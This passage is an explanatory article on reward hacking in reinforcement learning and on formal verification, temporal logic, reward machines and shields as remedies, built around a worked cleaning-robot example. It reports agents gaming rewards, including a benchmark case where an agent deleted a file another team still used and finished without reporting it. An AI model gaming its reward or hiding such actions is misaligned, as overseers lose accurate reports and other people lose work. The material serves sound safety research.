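# Formal Verification in Reinforcement Learning as a Remedy for Reward Hacking

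## Reward hacking, temporal logic and verification

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Reward hacking happens when the agent collects a lot of reward through behaviour that its designer did not intend. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and engineers have long used it on chip designs and safety-critical software. Some researchers propose using it to remedy reward hacking. They would specify in a formal logic what the agent must do or must never do, and put a verifier inside training so that the agent cannot carry out the unwanted behaviour, rather than merely receiving little reward for it.

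### States, actions and discounted reward

The standard model of a learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumption that the agent knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, which it has to discover by acting and observing the results.

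A run of a policy π yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The run's discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the return of an endless run finite and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, and the learner's only task is to find a policy with a high J.

Take a cleaning robot in a room with five units of dirt scattered over the floor and a bin that already holds one unit. The robot earns one point per unit of dirt that it puts in the bin, and γ is 0.9, so a point at step t counts 0.9ᵗ. Fetching a scattered unit takes four steps. A robot that clears the floor honestly therefore earns points at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, for a return of

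0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + 0.9¹² + 0.9¹⁶ + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.68.

The robot can also tip the bin, which spills one unit right beside it, and put that unit back on the next step. Doing this forever earns a point every two steps:

0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 4.26.

Changing the discount factor does not help. The tipping robot collects at every even step, which includes all five steps at which the honest robot collects, so tipping earns a higher return for any γ between 0 and 1.

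A better learning algorithm does not help either. Alechina and Logan's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* uses Q-learning as its running illustration. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After a step that gives reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves that estimate slightly towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With enough exploration of a finite MDP, the estimates settle on a policy of maximal value. The designer's wish for a clean floor affects this calculation only through r. In this room, the maximal value is at least 4.26, so a policy that achieves it cannot be the honest one.

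Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned in a footnote that an agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of that textbook, describes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, and recommends rewarding a clean floor instead, with one point per clean square per time step. This is good advice, but designers don't always follow it because, as the 1995 footnote pointed out, the cleanness of a floor is harder to measure than the weight of some dirt. A measurement can also create a new loophole. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

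### What counts as reward hacking

Call the reward that the agent trains on the proxy, and the reward that expresses what the designer wants the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

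J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if one ranks π′ above π and the other ranks them the opposite way. For the robot, let π be honest cleaning and π′ tipping. Under the proxy, their values are 1.68 and 4.26. Let the true reward be one point for every step at which the floor is clean. The honest robot finishes at step 20 and earns reward from then on, for a value of 0.9²⁰ / 0.1, or about 1.22. The tipping robot never cleans up the five scattered units, so it earns nothing. The true reward therefore ranks honest cleaning above tipping, the reverse of the proxy's ranking, so this pair is hackable.

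It is not obvious which proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot with three equally important rooms to clean. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the proxy then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

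Their main theorem states that if the set of policies contains an open set, as the set of all randomised policies does, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state and action. Each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of visit counts, and unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy increases one value and decreases the other. For finite sets of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this guarantee by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

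The definition is deliberately strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, including policies that no training run would ever produce, so the theorem shows that optimising a proxy could go wrong, not that it will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative definition that is closer to practice. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, where average speed correlates with shorter commutes. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. This gives a threshold for hacking, but one that depends on the choice of base policy.

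Experiments suggest that reward hacking in the strict sense does occur. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. They also describe a typical pattern in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The cleaning robot, for example, might first learn that dirt in the bin earns points, making the floor cleaner as it learns, and only later discover tipping.

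The problem persists in the most capable agents. In December 2026, the AI-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the cases. An agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of compiled files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

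The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries, so it covers more than a reversal between two reward functions. It is also run on finished agents, without access to the rewards that trained them. The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the best score in the table is above zero, and the differences between models are far too large to be noise.

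### Linear temporal logic

A reward function assigns a number to each step, whereas a specification classifies whole runs as acceptable or unacceptable. The natural score for a policy under a specification is the probability that its run is acceptable. The most common specification language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs.

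LTL formulas start from labels, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. The cleaning robot needs three: *tip* (the bin lies on its side), *clean* (the floor has no dirt on it) and *dirty* (the floor has some). A labelling function maps each state to the labels that hold there, so that a run of the robot becomes a sequence of sets of labels, and a formula is true or false of that sequence. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe labels as the simplest Boolean observations that one can make of a state. Everything else comes from combining them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four operators for time:

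- X φ, "next φ": φ holds at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.

Three formulas cover most of what the robot's owner might want. G ¬tip, read as "always, not tip", means that the bin never lies on its side. F clean, read as "eventually, clean", means that at some point the floor has no dirt on it. G(dirty → F clean), read as "always, if dirty, then eventually clean", means that whenever there is dirt on the floor, the floor is clean at some later point. The formulas are easy to confuse without trying them on particular behaviours.

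| Behaviour of the robot | Proxy return | G ¬tip | F clean | G(dirty → F clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the floor, then stops | 1.68 | true | true | true |
| Tips and re-collects forever | 4.26 | false | false | false |
| Clears the floor, then tips and re-collects forever | 2.19 | false | true | true |
| Stands still | 0 | true | false | false |

The third row shows why the owner needs the formula about tipping. A robot that does its job and then starts to cheat satisfies both formulas about cleanness, because the floor becomes clean again after every spill. It still gets more reward than the honest robot.

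The operators "next" (X) and "until" (U) are useful when the order of events matters. Alechina and Logan describe a boat on a circular course that earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the course. Their specification of proper racing has one clause per tile, of the form G(up → X(¬up U right)). This clause means that whenever the boat touches the "up" tile, it must stay off that tile from the next step until it reaches the "right" tile. Shuttling violates the clause the first time the boat returns to the tile.

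Engineers use signal temporal logic for quantities such as speed and distance, where yes-or-no labels are too coarse. Its formulas compare measurements with thresholds, as in "within 10 seconds the distance to the wall exceeds half a metre". It also assigns each run a number, called the robustness, that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula.

### Safety and liveness

If the robot tips the bin once, it permanently violates G ¬tip. But it never violates F clean at any particular moment, because however long the floor has been dirty, the robot might still clean it later.

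*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines both kinds of property exactly. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into a run that satisfies it. G ¬tip is a safety property, while F clean and G(dirty → F clean) are liveness properties. Every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

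The distinction between safety and liveness matters for any scheme that intervenes while the agent is acting. A monitor can catch a safety violation when it occurs, or beforehand if it has a model of what comes next. But it can never establish by observation that a liveness property has failed, because the required event could still happen later. Designers often replace an open-ended "eventually" with a deadline for this reason. "The floor is clean within 20 steps" is a safety property, because a run has already failed if the floor is still dirty at step 20.

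Safety properties also have a weakness, which is that a system can satisfy prohibitions by doing nothing. As the last row of the table shows, a robot that stands still never tips the bin. The newsletter Computer Things claims that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, which is slightly too strong because a safety property can require movement at every step.

Safety and liveness properties also require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the bad event. A liveness proof usually uses a quantity that must eventually run out. For the honest robot, this is the number of units on the floor, which goes from five to zero and never rises. The argument fails for a robot that tips the bin, because tipping puts units back on the floor.

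### Automata and model checking

A computer cannot check a formula about endless runs directly against an endless run. The standard method is to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels step by step and tracks the formula's status. The automaton for G ¬tip has two states, "fine" and "broken". It starts in "fine", moves to "broken" the first time it reads *tip*, and stays there. The automaton for G(dirty → F clean) also has two states, "waiting" while the floor is dirty and "satisfied" while it is clean, but here a run is accepted if the automaton visits "satisfied" infinitely often. Machines with this acceptance rule are called Büchi automata, and every LTL formula can be translated into an automaton of this general family. The automaton's state is a small memory that holds exactly as much history as the formula needs.

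Model checking combines the automaton with a model of the system and explores every reachable combination of their states. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has at most 14 states, since there can be zero to six units on the floor and the bin can be upright or on its side. Pairing each of these with the two states of the automaton for G ¬tip gives at most 28 combinations. The model checker starts with five units on the floor, an upright bin and the automaton in "fine", and follows every possible step until it finds no new combinations. If it never reaches "broken", no run of any length tips the bin. This search can prove a property of infinitely many runs because they all pass through the same few combinations.

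If the search reaches "broken", the path that led there is a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the specification. Here the counterexample is a single step, tipping the bin. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, so the model checker reports a path that leads into a loop. Checking F clean for a robot that can take any action could produce the loop "tip, re-collect, tip, re-collect", in which the floor never becomes clean. This loop is the reward hack, and the search finds it without any training.

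Whether G ¬tip ("the robot never tips its bin") holds depends on which actions the model checker explores. The formula is false if the checker explores every action open to the robot, since the robot is physically able to tip its bin, but true if it follows only the actions that the honest policy takes. When actions have random outcomes, probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute the probability that a run satisfies the formula, so the requirement can become "the chance of tipping the bin is below one in a million".

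Testing gives a weaker guarantee than verification. Manganaris and colleagues contrast verification with falsification, a search for inputs that make the system violate its specification. Falsification is often good at finding bugs, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none, whereas a completed model check rules out every violation in the model. If the real robot can knock the bin over by reversing into it and the model has no such transition, the proof doesn't cover that accident.

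In ordinary engineering, a person reads the verifier's counterexample and repairs the design. When verification is part of training, the verifier can send the counterexample to the learner instead.

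## The argument for excluding behaviour by construction

The case for putting the verifier inside training rests on four premises:

1. The designer can write the unwanted behaviour as a formula.
2. The designer can tie training to the formula, so that the resulting policy satisfies it.
3. A computer can carry out the check on systems of useful size.
4. The model and the labels behind the check match the world.

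Therefore the behaviour does not occur, however much reward it would bring.

The argument assumes nothing about the reward function. If every policy that training can produce satisfies G ¬tip, then the highest-scoring one does too, whether a unit of dirt is worth one point or a million. Without this guarantee, a better learner is more likely to find the hack in a bad reward function, but here it only searches the same set of policies more thoroughly, and none of them tips the bin.

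Premise 1 requires less than a good reward function does. A safe proxy has to rank practically every pair of policies correctly, whereas the formula only has to describe one thing that must not happen. An owner who can't define a clean room can still require the bin to stay upright. However, the conclusion covers only that one thing. Once tipping is excluded, the honest robot earns the highest proxy return, but the proxy and the true reward still rank some other policies differently. A robot that fetches four units at full speed and ignores the fifth earns 1.55 on the proxy, while one that collects all five but takes five steps over each earns 1.34, even though only the second leaves the floor clean.

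When the argument fails, we can usually identify the false premise. If the robot learns to lift dirt out of an upright bin, the owner wrote the wrong formula. If it tips the bin in simulation, training did not enforce the formula. If the model checker runs out of memory, the verification is incomplete. If the real robot can reverse into the bin but the simulated one cannot, the simulation is inaccurate. Making one premise more likely to hold tends to make another less likely to hold. Manganaris and colleagues note that methods which support more complex specifications usually scale less well and need stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy.

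### Penalties, constraints and exclusion

The phrase "correct by construction" comes from hardware and software design. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways to achieve it. Engineers can alternate verification with the steps that build the system, as chip designers do, or change the building algorithm so that its output always satisfies the specification. In reinforcement learning, training excludes a behaviour by construction if it cannot produce a policy that shows the behaviour, at least in the model of the environment.

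A penalty is a weaker remedy than exclusion because it works only if it is large enough. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points per tip. It tips at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the penalties total 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) ≈ 2.37. Constant tipping still earns 4.26 − 2.37 = 1.89, against 1.68 for working without tipping. Raising the penalty to 0.6 cuts this to 1.42, but a robot that first clears the floor and then starts tipping still earns 1.85. Tipping stops being worthwhile only when the penalty reaches 0.9, because each tip leads to one point a step later, which is worth 0.9 at the moment of tipping.

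So a large enough penalty does work in this room, but how large it must be depends on how many points the hack earns. If the owner doubles the points for each unit of dirt, the penalty must double too. In a more complicated environment, nobody knows the required penalty in advance.

A constraint on expected cost sets a limit instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. In a constrained MDP, the learner maximises reward among the policies whose expected cost does not exceed a threshold. Let each tip have a cost of 1, discounted like the reward, and set the threshold at 0.5. Constant tipping has an expected cost of 4.74, so the constraint rules it out. But it allows a policy that tips forever in one run out of ten and cleans honestly in the other nine, which has an expected cost of 0.47 and an expected reward of 1.93. A threshold of zero would exclude tipping if the learner met it exactly.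 Practical algorithms usually approach the threshold by adjusting a penalty during training, and can overshoot it in the process.

Testing samples a policy's behaviour without changing it. If each test lasts 20 steps, a robot that starts tipping the bin only after it has cleared the floor passes every one. Verification after training would catch this robot, but the owner would still need a policy that doesn't tip the bin. With exclusion, the learner can never tip the bin, so its best possible return is the 1.68 available without tipping.

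### A penalty in a simulated cleaning task

Osei (2026) built a small simulation of almost exactly this problem in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The room is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The agent can move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward, which the agent never receives, is one point per unit of dirt delivered to the bin.

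Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were nearly the same, 24.0 for the policy that covered dirt and 23.9 for the honest one, but the first delivered nothing while the second delivered 3.6 units.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values q(s, a), on a single layout. After 500 episodes guided only by the sensor and a distance bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, the agent reached a reading of 23 by covering two units of dirt, and delivered none. A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2.0 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. It also reached 23, but it delivered two units and covered none.

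This result is encouraging, but it comes from one final run per agent on one layout, and the penalty does not explain all of the improvement. Half of each training batch for the penalised agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's.

The experiment also shows that a penalised behaviour can survive, because a penalty only makes it unprofitable and an imperfect learner can still do unprofitable things. Osei proves that in this grid the rise in the sensor reading equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost, where each covered unit and each unit the agent is still holding at the end costs 1. The penalised agent's reading rose by 3 with 2 deliveries, so its total cost was 1. It covered nothing, so it must have picked up a unit and never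 delivered it. Osei writes that the final policy is free of such abandonment, but the figures contradict this. (The first agent's figures are also inconsistent. Its reading should have risen by 3, from 20 to 23, but the check of the identity uses a rise of 2.) The penalty was twice the reward for picking up the unit, so the agent was probably not exploiting anything. Osei attributes its unfinished work to aimless movement near the edges of the grid.

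Osei also derives that a hard limit of K on each episode's cost would guarantee at least as many deliveries as the rise in the sensor reading minus K, in every episode and not just on average. Osei has not yet built this version. Deleting the "cover" action would limit the cost to 1, since the agent can hold only one unit. Reducing it to zero requires looking ahead, because the agent must not pick up dirt when it has too few steps left to reach the bin. Even then, an agent that stood still would satisfy the guarantee.

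### From careful engineering to guaranteed safe AI

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed verification among the things AI safety needed. It cited seL4, the core of an operating system, which programmers had checked mathematically against a formal specification, and proposed verifying the designs of AI systems too. It also warned that verification is harder for systems that learn.

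Later that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* briefly connected verification to reward hacking. One of the ten remedies it suggests is "careful engineering", which includes formal verification or practical testing of parts of the system. Its example is a buffer overflow, a programming error that an agent could exploit to give itself a very high reward. The remedy is therefore aimed at bugs in the software around the agent, and the paper acknowledges that it will not catch all of them. It would not stop the tipping robot, because a formally verified dirt counter would still correctly count and reward every unit of dirt the robot collected again.

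In the same year, Seshia and colleagues considered the behaviour of the whole system. They called correct-by-construction design perhaps the toughest of their five challenges. They expected it to be difficult or impossible in many settings, including self-driving cars, and recommended adding run-time checks and a simple verified backup controller.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Tegmark's reason, given in the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), is that guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, so harm has to be impossible.

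Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this ambition into a general framework with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, either as a proof or as a bound on the probability of failure. These components correspond to premises 4, 1 and 3 respectively. Premise 2 has no matching component because the framework does not require the AI system to be built in any particular way, although Dalrymple and colleagues call integrating formal methods into training crucial.

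Proponents of formal verification argue that testing is not a sufficient basis for trust. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

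The framework requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. This bears directly on reward hacking, because a system that has done so has nothing further to optimise. A robot that keeps its bin upright has satisfied G ¬tip and cannot score higher, whereas a robot rewarded through the dirt counter can always increase its reward.

The framework also shows how much premise 4 matters. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

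The main objection, made in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that the framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate, and the speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. How much moving the problem helps depends on the system. Moving it into a model of a room with 14 states is progress, because a person can check every state. But a model of how people respond to advice may be harder to get right than the original safety question is to answer.

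### Why proponents don't train first and verify later

If verification doesn't depend on how a policy was produced, the obvious plan is to train the policy in the ordinary way and then verify it. A proof gives the same guarantee whether it is found during training or afterwards. The objections to this plan concern how likely it is to produce a proof at all.

In the simplest example in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier tries to prove that no sensor reading within the range of the noise makes the policy choose "forward". In the worst case, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the neural network. A successful proof covers only a single decision, and a policy that is sound at each step can still end up in an unsafe state as small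 errors build up. Proofs about whole runs need a model of the environment and considerably more computation.

A network trained only for reward may be too hard to verify, whereas training can favour policies that are practical to verify. A failed check also does not fix the policy. The verifier would reject the tipping robot, but retraining on the same reward would lead to tipping again. To prevent this, the designer has to use the counterexample to change the training, which makes verification part of the training loop.

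The plan also assumes that learning ends. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training first and verifying later "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" for agents that must keep adapting. A proof about one policy does not cover the policy produced by the next update. When training takes place in the physical world, a check at the end also cannot prevent the robot from tipping bins during training.

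Waiting has one advantage. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) warned in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that models trained to be easy to verify could learn to exploit loopholes in the specification, much as agents exploit a reward function. They were discussing specifications learned from people, but a handwritten formula can have loopholes too. Training does not push a model to exploit a formula that plays no part in it, so a designer would do well to hold a few formulas back for a final check.

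In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk under the same title, Tegmark (2025) proposes a way to avoid verifying the network. Powerful networks would discover algorithms, but only ordinary code with a proof of correctness would be deployed. A person writes the specification, and an AI system writes the code and the proof. By November 2025, this worked for 82% of problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The approach suits tasks that can be solved by a program a prover can handle, but it leaves open what to do about skills that exist only as a trained network.

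### Where a formula can enter training

A formula can affect training through the reward, the set of allowed actions, or the decision to accept a policy. Delgrange's proposal uses all three.

The designer translates the formula into an automaton that monitors the run and rewards the agent for satisfying the formula. This replaces a crude proxy with one that has an exact meaning. The reward still only gives the agent an incentive, so the argument for exclusion also needs a guarantee that the learner finds a policy that satisfies the formula. Manganaris and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that encourage a policy to meet its specification from methods that prove it does.

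To restrict the agent's actions, a component called a shield removes any that could lead to a violation before each choice, and the agent picks from the rest. If the shield's model correctly predicts which actions tip the cleaning robot's bin, the robot never tips it, even on the first day of training, when the robot is acting almost at random.

When the formula is used to decide which policies to accept, the agent can explore freely, and a verifier checks each candidate policy. A candidate proved to satisfy the formula replaces the current policy, and the verifier sends any counterexample back to the learner. The robot may tip its bin thousands of times in simulation, but no policy that tips it in the verifier's model is used on the owner's floor.

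## Turning a formula into a reward

Compiling a formula into a reward, which an existing learning algorithm then maximises, changes training less than any other way of using the formula. With this method, premise 2 holds only if the policy that earns the most compiled reward is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

### The standard method

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the approach that most papers take:

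1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts the runs that satisfy it.
2. Form the product of the automaton and the MDP. Each state of the product is a pair, made of a state of the environment and a state of the automaton.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions, so that a high total goes with acceptance.
4. Run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning on the product.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants F clean ∧ G ¬tip, meaning that the floor is clean at some point and the bin never lies on its side. The automaton needs three states. It starts in "working" and moves between them according to the labels it reads.

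| Current state | Reads *tip* | Reads *clean* without *tip* | Reads neither | Reward for arriving here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | broken | done | working | 0 |
| done | broken | done | done | 0.1 |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | 0 |

The last column turns the automaton into a reward machine. A reward machine has a finite set of states, an initial state, an update rule that picks the next state based on what has just happened, and a reward rule that assigns a number to each step. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state.

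The reward of 0.1 is 1 − γ for a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a run that reaches "done" at step k and stays there earns 0.9ᵏ in total. The honest robot clears the floor at step 20 and earns 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A robot that tips its bin from the start or stands still earns nothing. A robot that clears the floor and then starts tipping collects a single reward of 0.1 at step 20, worth 0.012 after discounting. Tipping no longer increases the robot's total reward, and the owner did not have to work out the size of a penalty.

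The product in step 2 gives the learner the memory it needs. If the robot tips its bin and then stands it up again, the room looks the same as before, but the future rewards are different because the automaton is now in "broken". Q-learning on the room alone would average the two situations into one estimate, while on the product it keeps a separate estimate for each pair of room state and automaton state. The room's 14 states and the automaton's three give at most 42 pairs, though longer formulas can need far larger automata.

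Some tasks require this memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the reward is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current transition, and the car maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. A car that visits the station once and then waits forever has the same average as a car that waits forever from the start, because one detour doesn't change the long-run average. No memoryless reward can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine that counts visits up to two can.

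### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

The machine above gives no reward until the floor is clean, and a robot that explores at random may never clean it. When the formula is about measurements such as distances and angles, the designer can instead use the run's robustness score as the reward.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, proposed training robots on this score. They named reward hacking as the problem and cited the office robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that makes a mess in order to clean it up. Their score follows the structure of the formula:

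- A comparison f(s) < c scores c − f(s).
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, and "eventually" takes the highest.

A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it. Suppose the formula is "eventually s is below 10" and s is 11 and then 5. The two steps score −1 and 5, so the run scores 5.

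Li and colleagues first tested the score on a simulated arm with three joints. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal, stay there and avoid two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order and avoid three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two handmade ones. One gave fixed amounts for goals and collisions, and the other was based on distances, with coefficients they tuned. On the easier task, the tuned distance reward worked about as well as robustness. On the harder one, robustness worked much better than either, and the arm learned nothing useful with the fixed amounts. These comparisons favour robustness somewhat, because Li and colleagues also used it to judge all the policies.

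Their test on a physical robot doesn't have this weakness. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the gripper never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to stay closed until then, and to stay open afterwards. During training, Li and colleagues took the toaster away and penalised the gripper for entering the space where it would stand. After 800 practice attempts of about six seconds each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on a hand-designed reward never learned when to let go of the bread.

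However, the agent can also exploit robustness in new ways. Requirements joined by "and" receive the lowest of their individual scores, so the agent works on whichever requirement currently scores worst. Li and colleagues warn that if one requirement's score varies on a different scale from the others, the agent may spend all its effort on that requirement. They rescaled the scores by hand to prevent this.

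Averaging causes a more serious problem. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) that a policy with high expected robustness may still violate the formula often. Suppose a robot must always stay more than half a metre from a wall. A policy that always keeps 0.6 metres away scores 0.1. A second policy stays 2.5 metres away in three runs out of ten, scoring 2, and comes within 0.4 metres in the other seven, scoring −0.1. The second policy has the higher expected score, 0.53, although it breaks the rule in 70% of runs.

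Robustness also depends on the whole run, so an algorithm that expects a reward at each step needs a record of the past. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid both problems by compiling the formula into a reward machine with clocks. Any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 from this machine satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, policies trained with the machine satisfied the formula more often on long tasks than policies trained on robustness.

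*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the graded scores but gives them as reward during the run. Its reward monitors use labels with values between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. For a pole balanced on a cart, the label *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians. To evaluate "always" and "eventually", the monitor only needs to store the lowest and highest values so far. It updates the reward at every step. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives no positive reward for the rest of the run.

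Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and handmade rewards in 12 simulated environments. They scored agents on task completion, which the agents never saw, averaged over training. Graded monitors beat yes-or-no monitors in 11 environments. The difference was largest in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, where graded monitors scored 94.8% and yes-or-no monitors 4.8%. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world, where graded monitors scored 59.0% and yes-or-no monitors 62.2%. This contradicts the claim that graded monitors always do at least as well. Handmade rewards did best in nine of the 12 environments, but Adalat and Belardinelli note that such rewards sometimes use information the agent can't observe, whereas their formulas did not.

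Cutting off reward after a violation is still only a penalty, equal to whatever the agent would have earned in the rest of the run. That is a lot at the beginning and almost nothing at the end. If the cleaning robot could gain something by tipping its bin on the last step, a monitor that gives zero reward after violations would hardly discourage it.

### How discounting can reverse the ranking

Even a correct formula and automaton can produce a reward that the agent can hack. Suppose the last unit of dirt lies behind the bin. The robot can squeeze past the bin and have the floor clean in 2 steps, but it knocks the bin over with probability 0.2. It can also take a 10-step detour that never touches the bin. The robot stops once the floor is clean.

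The detour satisfies F clean ∧ G ¬tip with probability 1, and the short cut with probability 0.8. The reward machine from the table ranks them the other way round:

short cut: 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648

detour: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

The compiled reward and the probability of satisfying the formula are a hackable pair under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Discounting adds a preference for speed that the formula does not contain, so a perfect learner would take the short cut and knock over the bin one time in five.

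The detour has the higher expected return if γ¹⁰ > 0.8γ², so γ must exceed the eighth root of 0.8, or about 0.9725. A designer who knew this could set γ to 0.98. But the threshold depends on the chance of knocking over the bin. If that chance is 1%, γ must exceed 0.9987, and if it is 0.1%, γ must exceed 0.99987. The designer usually doesn't know this probability and so can't calculate a safe discount factor in advance.

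### Choosing which transitions to reward

Formulas about endless behaviour raise a further problem, even without discounting. An early method, published by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, translates the formula into a Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs, each containing a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it takes the bad transitions only finitely often and some good transition infinitely often. The method picks one pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for at least one pair, maximising the reward produces such a policy.

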